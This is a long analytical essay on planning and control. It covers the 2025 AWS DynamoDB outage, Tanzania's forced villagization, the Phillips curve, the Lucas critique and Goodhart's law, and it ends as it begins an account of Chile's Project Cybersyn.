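Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its customers in northern Virginia and many of its own services lost access to a database called DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the failure to software that manages internet addresses.

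Programs find the database by looking up its name in a directory, which gives them the numerical addresses of working machines. The list of addresses changes constantly, so AWS automated the updates. One program, the Planner, wrote new plans for the directory, and three copies of another, the Enactor, applied them. AWS ran the copies in separate locations so that the work could continue if one failed.

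Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor, whose check was by then out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database in the region. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the directory by hand.

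Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted almost twelve hours longer. The software that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all, the attempts took so long that they expired and went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, so the engineers had to work out a recovery by limiting new requests and restarting selected machines. Later, network settings arrived late, which caused automatic health checks to remove working equipment from service until engineers turned off the automatic removal. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

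The outage meets Perrow's condition of interactive complexity because it arose from an unforeseen interaction between two programs meant to back each other up. This fault could not have occurred with only one Enactor. The outage also mostly meets the condition of tight coupling, since systems that needed a new connection to the database failed at once. But servers already running kept running, and engineers had more time to diagnose the fault and improvise than the crew at Three Mile Island had.

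It is less clear whether the outage was inevitable. The fault was a design error of the kind Leveson and colleagues describe, and a second check just before each change would probably have prevented the outage. Perrow could reply that software this large will contain other such errors. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity the health checks can remove at once, which loosens the coupling.

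InfoQ (2025) reports that customers debated whether to spread their systems over several regions. Those who already kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell out of sync with the tables in Virginia. But for about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not log in from any region, because a defect made the software in every region call a service in Virginia.

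## Forced villagization in Tanzania

Between 1973 and 1976, the government of Tanzania moved millions of farmers and herders from scattered homesteads into planned villages. It wanted rural people to live where officials could provide services and direct their farming. The people it moved already had farms and usually had good reasons for living where they did.

### From persuasion to force

Scott cites an estimate that about 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived scattered across the land at independence in 1961. President Julius Nyerere argued in 1962 that the state could not bring schools, hospitals, clean water or tractors to people who lived so far apart. He also feared that a class of rich farmers would emerge and turn their neighbours into hired labourers. In 1967 he proposed ujamaa villages, from a Swahili word that roughly means "familyhood". Under his plan, a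 few families would move closer together and start a communal plot, and their success would attract others. Nyerere said nobody could create socialist communities by compulsion.

Nyerere was less opposed to compulsion in farming. In the same period he wrote that the government might sometimes have to make farmers plant a certain acreage until they saw that it paid. In 1970 he decided that everyone in Dodoma, a dry region that had suffered a famine the year before, should move to villages within fourteen months. Officials there let it be known that only villagers would get famine relief.

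The party had already suppressed an association of villages that ran themselves. Young activists had founded communal villages on their own in the remote Ruvuma area, and fifteen of them belonged to the association. Nyerere had held up one of these villages as a model. When officials ordered each family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that it meant a lot of work for no profit. In 1968 the party banned the association and seized its assets.

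In late 1973 Nyerere made village living compulsory. Officials called the villages "planned" instead of ujamaa, and Johnston (1989), in *The Political Economy of Agricultural Development in Kenya and Tanzania*, notes that most of the new ones had little or no collective farming. Soldiers and militiamen arrived with trucks and told people to take down their houses and load them, or the authorities would do it. They burned many homes so that nobody could go back. In Dodoma, planning teams had spent one day on each village, and the national campaign stretched planners further. Regional officials competed to report the highest numbers, so they counted a few truckloads of angry people left beside surveyors' stakes as a village. Nyerere admitted that some officials had chosen sites without water or enough farmland, but he called it absurd to treat such cases as typical.

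Scott presents the campaign as a high-modernist design. Lal (2014), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, instead finds that ujamaa constantly moved between planning and improvisation, and she objects to describing the Tanzanian state as either too strong or too weak. The haste of the moves fits her description, since the government could empty a district in weeks but often had only a rough idea of where to put the people.

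### How many people moved

Nyerere reported that 2.0 million people lived in villages in 1973, 9.1 million in June 1975 and, in a later count, 13.1 million. He concluded that about 70 percent of Tanzanians had moved home in three years. The increase of 11 million is better read as an upper limit on the number who moved, because in some regions officials only relabeled existing settlements as villages. They largely spared rich, crowded areas such as Kilimanjaro from relocation, where farmers already lived close together and grew coffee that earned foreign exchange. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), a review of Scott's book, the economist J. Bradford DeLong puts the number at five million farmers and their families. Johnston says that half the population moved within two years.

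The share of people who ended up in villages is less uncertain. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues report in *State Building in a Diverse Society* (2025) that more than 80 percent of rural people lived in registered villages by the end of 1976, and that most had moved less than 8 kilometres.

### What officials gained and farmers lost

In its 1978 plan, the government said it could now identify the people able to work in each village and the land available to farm. Officials liked to put villages along main roads, with the houses in straight lines. They grouped households in tens, and in theory each group was responsible for its own strip of the communal field. Surveyors laid out private plots as equal rectangles, and farming advisers wanted a single crop in each. Under one tea scheme, growers had to plant in a single block because this made the advisers' work easier.

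Concentrating people in villages also made planting rules easier to enforce. In one region, officials announced that nobody could go to market or ride a bus without proof that they were cultivating seven and a half acres.

But the new records were less accurate than they looked. Communal fields were usually much smaller than the reports claimed, and village leaders did not like to fine neighbours who stayed away from the fields. Farmers had become easier to count, but officials still lost track of much of the harvest. Johnston cites an estimate that, from the 1970s to 1984, farmers sold about 75 percent of marketed maize outside official channels.

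Farmers lost land they knew how to use. Some had based their whole cropping pattern on fields that flooded every year, and had to leave them for poor soil on higher ground. Scott reports that roughly 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation. Crowding exhausted the nearest fields and firewood and helped cholera and cattle diseases spread. Farmers who had to plant one crop in a single block could no longer spread their risk across scattered plots on different soils.

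The distance between homes and fields also mattered. If a family moved 5 kilometres and kept its old field, walking there and back at 4 kilometres an hour would take two and a half hours a day, and nobody would be near the crop at night to chase off animals.

The short moves also weaken Scott's argument about the loss of local knowledge. A farmer who moved 5 kilometres still knew the local rainfall and many of the local soils. The loss of knowledge was surely worse in Ethiopia, where a military government began a similar campaign in 1985 and claimed to have settled 4.6 million people within about a year. It sent some highland farmers to distant lowland camps, where most of what they knew about their fifteen or so crops was useless.

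### Drought, oil prices and crop prices

Nobody knows how much food Tanzania grew in these years. Johnston quotes Philip Raikes, a specialist on the country's farming, who thought that neither the level nor the trend of food production per person was certain. Imports are easier to measure, and Johnston gives these figures for maize, rice and wheat:

| Year | Net grain imports (thousand tons) |
|---|---|
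| 1966/67 | 13 |
| 1973/74 | nearly 450 |
| 1974/75 | about 270 |
| 1975/76 | about 190 |
| Late 1970s | around 100 a year |
| 1980/81 | about 390 |

Scott blames the forced moves for a disastrous fall in production and for the huge food imports of 1973 to 1975, but the timing does not fit very well. Imports peaked in 1973/74, while most people moved after the order of late 1973, so the peak probably made up mainly for a harvest that farmers had planted before they moved. Villagization could have slowed the recovery and may explain part of the imports in the next two years. It is a poor explanation for the jump in imports in 1980/81, several years after the moves had ended.

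Drought is the obvious alternative explanation for the food shortages of 1973/74, and Johnston accepts that it contributed significantly. A chapter from the United Nations University cites the economist Andrew Coulson's view that rainfall figures for the decade do not support drought as the cause of the shortages. Rainfall over a decade can look normal despite one very bad year, so Coulson's argument is weaker for the first year of the crisis than for the crisis as a whole.

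The government blamed outside events, including the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979. Higher oil prices left less money for other imports and made it harder to transport crops. But most of the fall in Tanzania's export volumes came between 1974 and 1977, before its export prices had fallen seriously relative to its import prices. Kenya also paid more for oil, yet its income per person grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1965 to 1984, compared with 0.9 percent in Tanzania. The comparison points to causes inside Tanzania, but it can't isolate the effect of the villages because Kenya also had better roads and different farm policies.

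One of those causes was crop pricing. The state bought maize at the same price everywhere, no matter how far it had to transport the crop. This subsidized growers in the remote Southern Highlands and gave those near the capital, Dar es Salaam, a reason to sell elsewhere. Official marketing agencies also took a large cut, and an overvalued currency reduced what exporters earned. A second chapter from the United Nations University shows that maize deliveries to official buyers fell from 223,000 tons in 1978–79 to 105,000 in 1980–81. Part of that fall must have come from farmers switching buyers. The chapter also shows that food imports rose from 9.5 percent of the value of farm exports in 1970 to 37 percent in 1980, but falling exports would have raised this ratio even if food imports had stayed the same.

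The evidence from export crops is mixed. Between the early and late 1970s, output of cashew nuts, which small farmers grew, fell by a third, while output of coffee, much of it from areas the campaign had spared, rose slightly. That difference is consistent with villagization having reduced output, but coffee prices also rose sharply in 1976 and 1977, and output of sisal, which grew mainly on large plantations, fell by even more than that of cashews. Villagization probably reduced harvests for a few years, on top of a drought, and bad pricing then kept food scarce in official shops for much longer.

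### Soviet collectivization and two kinds of success

Stalin's government began forcing Soviet peasants onto collective farms on a large scale in 1929. The state took more grain even as harvests fell, and famine killed millions in 1932 and 1933. Estimates of the deaths vary. Scott, in a passage DeLong quotes, says the high ones, around 10 million, had gained credibility as archives opened. Scott nevertheless thinks collectivization served the state's purposes, because it let officials decide what to plant, hold down rural incomes and take a large share of the crop. Suppose, for example, that peasants harvest 100 tons and the state takes 30. If the harvest falls to 80 tons and the state takes 40, the peasants keep 40 tons instead of 70, a drop of 43 percent, although output fell by only 20 percent. The state gets more grain and can predict its supply better, because the peasants absorb the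 whole loss.

Success for the centre can therefore mean disaster for the people it controls. Tanzania's campaign served the centre less well than Stalin's did. It settled people where officials wanted them, but official purchases of the main food crops fell sharply between 1970/71 and 1974/75. For the people, it was far less terrible. Scott attributes this to a weaker state that would not use Stalin's methods, and to farmers who could run away, smuggle crops or work slowly on the communal field. Their evasion made the harvest hard to predict, but it also gave them some protection.

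### Schools, services and national identity

The villages did bring some of the services Nyerere had promised. A 2012 doctoral thesis by Philip Osafo-Kwaako, summarized by Carlitz and colleagues, a team that includes him, found that formerly villagized areas had more schooling and public services but lower household consumption. *The effect of the Universal Primary Education program on consumption* (2021) finds that the primary school programme of 1974 to 1978 widened access to school, and that education brought larger returns in self-employment outside farming than in farming. In African Arguments' *Tanzania*, Lesira Samburi, a Maasai villager, recalls that his community was angry at first but that most people came to value the better services. This is only one person's recollection, and the article also reports that the state sometimes jailed its critics without trial.

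Carlitz and colleagues looked at national identity. Children in the villages went to state schools that taught in Swahili and, from the fourth year, offered political education about the nation. The team compared survey answers from people who had been of primary school age during the policy with answers from people slightly too old or too young. They did this across 52 districts, using the share of rural people living in registered villages in 1978. In simplified form, the estimate is

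Effect = (*S*ₕ − *O*ₕ) − (*S*ₗ − *O*ₗ)

where *S* is the average strength of national identity among the school-age group, *O* is the average among the others, and h and l stand for districts with high and low villagization. A lasting difference between districts that affects all ages cancels out, and so does a difference between generations that is the same everywhere.

About two decades after the policy ended, a one-standard-deviation increase in villagization was associated with a 0.23-standard-deviation increase in identification with Tanzania rather than with an ethnic group. Men in the school-age group were also 6.1 percentage points more likely to marry a woman from another ethnic group. The effect appeared only among people who had attended primary school, and it was barely evident among those who started after the policy ended. The researchers therefore attribute it more to school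 lessons than to relocation, although they think the lessons worked better where relocation had broken up the old local authorities.

The same people did not trust other ethnic groups any more than before. They were also more willing to accept one-party rule and less inclined to demand democratic accountability, so even this success partly benefited the central government.

On average, 95 percent of a district's rural people lived in villages, and the lowest share was 52 percent, so the study can't show what would have happened with no villages. It also uses each person's present district, although the team calculates that selective migration is unlikely to explain much of the result. Osafo-Kwaako's thesis found instead that villagization strengthened ethnic identity. But it left out the people who were at school in the villages during the policy, so its different result is consistent with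 the idea that the combination of school and village mattered.

### Hayek's argument and DeLong's complaint

In his review, DeLong mainly complains that Scott rebuilt the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning and barely credited him. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is never all in one place. Each person has a small part, often incomplete and sometimes in conflict with what others believe. A farmer knows which field stays wet in June, and a trader knows which road has washed out. Much of this changes before anyone could report it, and people who gain nothing by reporting it may not bother.

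Hayek thought that markets let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If maize runs short in one town, its price rises there. Traders bring more and families eat something else, even if none of them knows why it ran short. Socialist economists such as Oskar Lange replied that planners could imitate a market and also correct its faults. Hayek answered that a planning board could never give the people on the spot the freedom and incentives to act on what they knew. Tanzania's single maize price illustrates what he had in mind, because it hid the cost of transport from the people deciding where to grow maize.

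Scott mentions Hayek, once approvingly on exactly this point, but DeLong found no reference to the 1945 essay. DeLong suspects that Scott feared seeming to favour unregulated markets. In his introduction, Scott denies that he is making Hayek's case and says that his conclusions apply equally to standardization by markets. DeLong calls the claim about markets "at best undemonstrated". He says that shoppers buy tasteless, machine-picked tomatoes because they are cheap, and that firms that ignore their workers' skill lose business to firms that use it.

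DeLong is right about the debt, but the maize blight of 1970 supports Scott's view of markets more than DeLong allows. Competing seed companies put the same cytoplasm in most of the American crop without a planner directing them. They replaced it within two years, however, while Tanzania kept its village policy until 1982. Markets can evidently produce dangerous uniformity, but losses give firms a reason to abandon it that a one-party state may not have.

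There is also a difference between the two men's ideas that DeLong doesn't discuss. A farmer can learn from a price that maize is scarce, but not how deep to plant it in a particular field. Mētis includes this second kind of knowledge, and a market can leave people free to use it but can't pass it on.

### Missing knowledge or coercion

Scott believes that even with more time, skill and tact, the state could not have gathered and used the information its plan needed. A farming scheme from before the campaign gives his view some support, because ignorance was enough to ruin the scheme without any mass removal of farmers. After the Second World War, the colonial government and a British company tried to clear 3 million acres of Tanganyikan bush for peanuts. They bypassed African farmers and relied on machines, after a survey that took only nine weeks and was done much of the time from the air.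 By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the land and harvested fewer nuts than they had sown.

But simple local knowledge would have prevented many of the mistakes of the 1970s. Anyone who lived near a site without water could have told officials that it had none. Officials held village meetings but used them to lecture and give instructions. Raikes, whom Johnston quotes, argued that coercion keeps bad policies in place because officials blame any failure on peasants' stubbornness and so have no reason to change the plan.

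If people had been free to refuse, officials would also have needed to know much less, because families that expected to go hungry at the new site would have stayed at home. Many voluntary schemes of the 1960s failed too, but they did not involve most of the rural population. Officials' lack of knowledge explains why so many of the villages were badly placed, but coercion, one of Scott's four conditions for disaster, accounts for most of the harm because it made millions of people live with those mistakes. Better maps, or an AI to study them, might have helped officials find sites with water, but the party did not always act on what it was told. The Ruvuma villagers had already told it that tobacco would not be profitable, and it shut down their association.

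## The Phillips curve and people who adapt to policy

Many Tanzanian farmers deliberately evaded the state's plans. People can also disrupt a plan without resisting it, if they notice what the government is doing and adjust their behavior to it. Economists learned this from the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment that looked stable in the 1960s and broke down in the 1970s.

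### A menu for policy

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared unemployment with wage growth in the United Kingdom from 1861 to 1957. Wages had risen faster when unemployment was low, presumably because employers who couldn't find workers offered higher pay. *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy* (Samuelson and Solow, 1960) applied the idea to the United States and named the curve after him. Later economists mostly used price inflation instead of wage growth.

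King (2008) describes Samuelson and Solow as presenting the curve as a menu for policy, from which a government could choose less unemployment and accept the inflation that went with it. Forder (2010) disputes this in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve*. He finds that their 1960 paper hardly treated the curve as a stable relation that governments could exploit, although economists often say it did.

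There is better evidence that economists later came to rely on the trade-off. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) points out that the trade-off had been part of the major forecasting models since the mid-1950s. He writes that by the 1970s people were using simulations from these models to argue for sustained inflation.

Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had warned in the late 1960s that the trade-off would not last. Workers care about what their wages will buy, so they bargain based on the inflation they expect. If prices rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper for employers, who hire more people. Workers then ask for raises to catch up, and unemployment returns to what Friedman called the natural rate. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, quotes his example of a central bank that tries to hold unemployment at 3 percent when the natural rate is higher. The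 bank would have to keep raising the growth rate of the money supply, and inflation would keep accelerating.

Economists had long disagreed about the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Humphrey (1986), in *The Early History of the Phillips Curve*, traces the dispute back at least to John Stuart Mill in 1833. Some thought the trade-off was permanent, some that it vanished once people's expectations adjusted, and others that governments could never exploit it, even briefly.

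### The 1970s and the Volcker disinflation

When Friedman's warning was published in March 1968, US unemployment was 3.6 percent, according to the economics website Macro Concordance. Consumer prices rose by about 4 percent that year. In 1975 they rose by about 9 percent while unemployment averaged 8.5 percent, and in 1980 they rose by more than 13 percent with unemployment at about 7 percent. Inflation and unemployment were both much higher in 1975 and 1980 than in 1968, so these years can't all lie on one downward-sloping curve.

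Oil prices also jumped in 1973 and 1979, and more expensive oil can raise prices and unemployment together, so the decade doesn't prove Friedman right by itself. But inflation had already climbed by 1970, before the first oil shock. Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, describe how economists first assumed that expected inflation shifted the curve by less than the full amount, which would have left a smaller but permanent trade-off. The experience of the 1970s and new theory persuaded them that it shifted the curve by the full amount.

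Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 1979 and tightened monetary policy sharply. Inflation fell to about 3 percent in 1983. Unemployment averaged nearly 10 percent in both 1982 and 1983, so people who lost their jobs bore much of the burden of making prices predictable again.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas generalized Friedman's point into an argument about what economists can learn from past data. Suppose that unemployment *u* depends on inflation π and on the inflation people expect, πᵉ:

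*u* = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

For years, inflation has varied a little around 2 percent, and people expect 2 percent. An economist who plots the data finds that the line *u* = 6 − 0.5π fits perfectly. According to this line, 6 percent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 percent. The table shows what happens when the government tries it.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
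| Old policy | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| New policy, at first | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| New policy, once people expect it | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Return to the old policy, at first | 2% | 6% | 7% |
| Old policy, once people expect it | 2% | 2% | 5% |

The government gets a brief fall in unemployment and then has higher inflation without lower unemployment. To hold unemployment at 3 percent, it would need 10 percent inflation once people expected 6, and 14 percent once they expected 10. To bring inflation back to 2 percent, it has to accept higher unemployment until people believe that inflation will stay low.

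In this example the line moves but keeps its slope. Lucas showed that the slope depends on policy too. Imagine a baker who sees the price of bread rise more than she expected. If customers want more bread, she should bake more, but if all prices are rising, she has nothing to gain from it. She can't tell which has happened, so she goes by experience. Let τ² be the variance of the price of bread relative to other prices, and σ² the variance of the general price level around what people expect. Her best guess is that a share

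θ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

of the surprise concerns bread alone. If the two variances are equal, she attributes half of it to her customers. If erratic policy triples σ², her share falls to a quarter, so she responds half as strongly. Other sellers reason the same way. The more a government relies on surprise inflation, the less extra output it gets from each surprise.

Economists had tried to test Friedman's claim by running the large forecasting models with permanently higher inflation. The models all showed a lasting fall in unemployment. Lucas replied that such tests were irrelevant. In the example, suppose that under the old policy a fraction ρ of any departure from 2 percent inflation carries over into the next year, and people know this. An economist who fits unemployment to this year's and last year's inflation, and adds the two coefficients, gets a "long-run" slope of −0.5(1 − ρ). If ρ is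 zero, four extra points of inflation seem to cut unemployment permanently by 2 points. If ρ is 0.75, they seem to cut it by half a point. The true permanent effect is zero in both cases, and the estimates differ only because inflation lasted longer under the old policy in the second case.

The argument is closely related to Merton's self-defeating predictions, and it applies beyond inflation. Lucas also examined a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect as if firms expected it to be permanent. But governments often offer such credits briefly, to stimulate a weak economy, and a firm that expects the credit to end has a strong reason to buy now. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the usual method implied. He thought the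 multiple would be somewhat smaller if the model allowed for delays in investment.

A model with this flaw can still forecast well over the next few quarters. Lucas noted that forecasters regularly adjusted their equations after a run of errors, and he thought their success was real. He objected only to treating that success as evidence that the models could compare policies. A forecaster who keeps shifting the line in the example would rarely be far wrong about the next quarter, but would learn nothing about the long-run effect of 6 percent inflation.

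### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed a related problem in the mid-1970s. Central banks had begun to set targets for money supply growth because it had been a good guide to spending and prices. In an account in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he recalls that these relationships weakened after the shocks of 1973 and 1974, as one might expect, but that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, as a throwaway joke, that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

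Banks can cause such a collapse by inventing new kinds of account. Suppose customers hold $100 billion in deposits that the central bank counts, and their spending follows their total deposits. The central bank limits growth in the counted deposits to 5 percent. Banks then attract another $10 billion into a new kind of account that the central bank doesn't count. The central bank has hit its target, but total deposits have grown by 15 percent.

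Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique overlap, and people often confuse them. Goodhart had observed that a measure becomes less informative once officials target it. Lucas derived his claim from the assumption that people choose sensibly given what they expect. His claim applies to any relation that depends on those choices, including ones no official was targeting, such as the link between tax credits and investment. Lucas's theory can also indicate how a relation will change, whereas Goodhart only warned that it probably would.

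The French door-and-window tax and the inflated village counts in Tanzania both fit Goodhart's description well. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into several types, and machine-learning researchers now study them in algorithms.

### Tests of the Lucas critique

Nearly all economists accept the logic of the critique but have had trouble finding its effects in data. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, checked the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Other studies had tested whether an estimated relation stayed stable when the policy behind it changed, and many found that it did. Ericsson and Irons got the same result for the demand for money in the United Kingdom. A later review of such tests, *An empirical critique of the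 Lucas critique* (2000), concluded that support for the critique disappeared once one discounted models with doubtful specifications.

A relation can look stable because it is stable or because the test is too weak to detect a change. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) investigated this by simulating economies in which the critique was true by construction, because people looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule for setting interest rates. He generated thirty years of quarterly data under one rule and thirty under another, basing the rules on estimates of how the Federal Reserve's behavior had changed. He then fitted a simple model that ignored expectations, the kind Lucas had warned against, and tested whether its coefficients differed between the two periods.

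He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules. If nothing had changed, the test would have reported a break about 5 percent of the time by chance. With forward-looking people and a real change of rule, it typically reported one 6 percent of the time, and no more than 16 percent for any combination. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on output, the highest figure rose to 45 percent. An economist with sixty years of data would usually miss the break, even knowing the date of the change.

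The weakness of the test is only part of the reason. The coefficients also changed little, so the simple model would not have misled policymakers much in these economies. Rudebusch adds that the model might be unsuitable for a policy outside past experience.

His experiment also leaves out part of what may have gone wrong in the 1970s. Rudebusch uses an estimate by the economist John Taylor that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by only 0.81 points for each point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, compared with 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. Under the earlier rule, borrowing became cheaper in real terms as inflation rose, which encouraged more spending and inflation. Rudebusch's method could not handle such an unstable rule, so he raised the response to 1.1. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, built a model in which a weak response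 leaves people's expectations unanchored. In their model, a shift in the policy rule as large as the historical one was enough to produce the later fall in the volatility of inflation and output.

### The slope of the curve

The critique seems to have mattered a great deal in the Volcker years. One common method relates the yearly change in inflation to the gap between unemployment and its natural rate. From 1960 to 1983, each point of unemployment above the natural rate went with a fall in inflation of 0.67 points a year. From 2000 to early 2019, the figure was 0.03. If unemployment is 4 points above its natural rate, the older estimate implies that inflation should fall by 2.7 points a year, and the newer one by about 0.1 points. Economists who had the older figure in mind were puzzled when inflation fell so little after the 2008 financial crisis.

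Either the curve had become much flatter or it had never been steep. Volcker's policy raised unemployment and, at the same time, convinced people that inflation would stay lower. Someone looking at a national graph would attribute the whole fall in inflation to unemployment.

Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* by comparing US states. All states have the same central bank, so a change in beliefs about its long-run policy should affect them alike and cancel out of the comparison. Nakamura (2022), a member of the team, gives the example of a recession in Texas but not in Illinois. If inflation falls much more in Texas, the curve is steep. The team built new price indexes for each state from the government's original price records, going back to 1978. They concentrated on goods and services that people buy locally, such as restaurant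 meals, because prices that companies set nationally would not respond to a recession in one state.

Hazell and colleagues found that the slope of the Phillips curve was already small in the early 1980s and fell by only about half after 1990. When they left out the adjustment for changes common to all states, the curve before 1990 looked 50 to 100 times steeper. In the 2021 draft of their paper, they calculate that long-run inflation expectations fell by about 4 percentage points between 1981 and 1986, which accounts for about two thirds of the fall in core inflation, which excludes food and energy. They assume that inflation moves one for one with long-run expectations, as their theory implies, and they use surveys of professional forecasters, whose views may differ from those of the people who set wages and prices.

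If Hazell and colleagues are right, the steep curve of the 1970s and early 1980s was largely a product of changing beliefs about policy, much as Lucas would have predicted. This is compatible with Rudebusch's results, because the Lucas critique may matter little when a central bank adjusts its rule within a familiar range but a great deal when people revise their view of what the bank is trying to do. In the most extreme cases, hyperinflations, the economist Thomas Sargent, whom Hazell and colleagues cite, showed that inflation tends to end abruptly when the policy regime changes, much faster than even a very steep Phillips curve could explain.

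### Models with expectations built in

Some economists responded to Lucas by building models from things that policy should not change, such as people's preferences and the technology available to firms. In principle, economists can use such a model to predict how people would behave under a policy that nobody has tried. Others adapted existing models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposed a way to run them while letting people's expectations adjust to each policy, and applied it to different rates of money growth.

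The new models are not always more stable than the old ones. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) found that some forward-looking models may be less stable when policy changes than better-fitting backward-looking models. If an economist gets people's preferences wrong, the model will predict the wrong response, however careful the derivation. People may also take years to understand a new policy, or never fully understand it.

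### Making the central bank predictable

Lucas also concluded that economists have some chance of estimating from past data how people will react to a policy if the government follows a rule that people understand. If it instead makes unannounced decisions case by case, people can only guess at its policy, and economists can't predict their reaction. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He argued that economists could never show from data that a capable official's judgement works better than a rule, though he did not claim that a rule always works better.

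A central bank with a rule limits its own behaviour so that other people can predict it, whereas in most of the earlier cases planners tried to make something else more predictable, such as trees or Tanzanian farmers. New Zealand adopted the first formal inflation target around 1990, and many other countries followed. In the worked example, people who trust a 2 percent target still expect 2 percent after a year at 4, so that year doesn't raise the next round of wage claims. The target also gives forecasters a good guess for inflation ten years ahead.

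The old trade-off, *u* = 6 − 0.5π, then fits the data again for as long as people expect 2 percent inflation. A government that wants lower unemployment before an election may be tempted to use the trade-off, but the line would stop fitting once it did.

Inflation became much steadier. Hall and Sargent credit Friedman's address with helping to bring low and stable inflation to all advanced countries. In the United States, Hazell and colleagues find that long-run expectations hardly moved after 1998, and they attribute the stability of inflation since the 1990s mainly to this. But the Federal Reserve announced its formal 2 percent target only in 2012, so the announcement can't have caused the earlier stability. The Fed's years of consistent behaviour after a painful disinflation probably did more to steady expectations.

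Controlling something well also makes it harder to study. Hazell and colleagues cite work showing that a central bank that offsets every swing in demand leaves only supply shocks in the inflation data. These shocks tend to raise inflation and unemployment together, so the Phillips curve can seem to vanish or even slope the wrong way while the bank is still relying on it. A perfect thermostat would create the same problem. The furnace would burn more fuel on cold days while the indoor temperature stayed the same, so someone who compared only fuel use and indoor temperature might conclude that the furnace gives no heat.

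### Inflation since 2021

The rise in prices after the pandemic was the hardest test of inflation targets so far. US consumer prices were about 9 percent higher in mid-2022 than a year earlier, the fastest increase in forty years. If the curve was as flat as Hazell and colleagues estimated, low unemployment caused only a small part of this. Disrupted supply chains and expensive energy probably caused much of the rest. Some economists also think the curve gets steeper when workers are very scarce, which data from calmer years would not show.

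Inflation then fell to about 3 percent by mid-2023, while unemployment stayed below 4 percent. During Volcker's disinflation, unemployment had reached nearly 10 percent. The contrast fits the view that people in 2022 still trusted the central bank to bring inflation down, so it did not have to win back that trust through a long recession. But supply chains were also recovering, which would have lowered inflation under almost any policy, so it is hard to say how much the target contributed. At the end of 2024 inflation was still just under 3 percent. The target gave people a reason to expect the surge to end, but it did not help forecasters predict the surge.

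## Chile's Project Cybersyn and the information a controller needs

In 1971 Chile's government set out to steady production across a whole sector of its economy, whereas a central bank with an inflation target tries to steady only one number. The government hired a British theorist of control to help, and together they began to build a system called Project Cybersyn. It drew on a theory, parts of which can be proved, about how much a controller has to know and how many different things it has to be able to do.

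### The invitation to Stafford Beer

Salvador Allende became president in November 1970 and promised to bring about socialism by legal means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. The historian Eden Medina writes in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) that workers had seized some factories against Allende's wishes, and that fewer than a quarter of the firms the state took over in his first year had been on its own list for takeover. She adds that the governing parties divided the managers' jobs equally among themselves, regardless of the talent each had to offer, and that workers sometimes refused to obey a manager from a rival party.

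Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at CORFO, Chile's state development agency. In July 1971 he wrote to Stafford Beer, a former steel executive who had founded management cybernetics. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and Beer applied it to firms. Beer replied that he would give up any of his other contracts to take part, and he arrived in November, charging $500 a day.

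### Five indicators per plant

The state computer agency could spare only one mainframe. Beer proposed connecting it to the factories by telex, a network of machines that send typed messages. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn* that the team found 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought but never installed.

Engineers visited the plants and chose about five indicators for each, such as the raw materials it used. One indicator was the share of workers absent each day, which the team took as a measure of social unease. Beer's early reports described a tool for real-time control, but each firm could send its figures only once a day.

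The software, Cyberstride, compared each new figure with an acceptable range. It also used statistical forecasting to judge whether a change was a brief anomaly, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend. It discarded normal figures. If a figure was out of range, the plan was to warn the firm's manager first and to tell CORFO only if the problem lasted beyond a set time. Beer called the choice of that time "designing freedom", because a longer delay left more decisions to the people at the firm.

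The daily routine seems to have been cruder. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office ran the figures through the computer every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the managers. If he remembered correctly, the team skipped the step that was supposed to protect the firms' independence.

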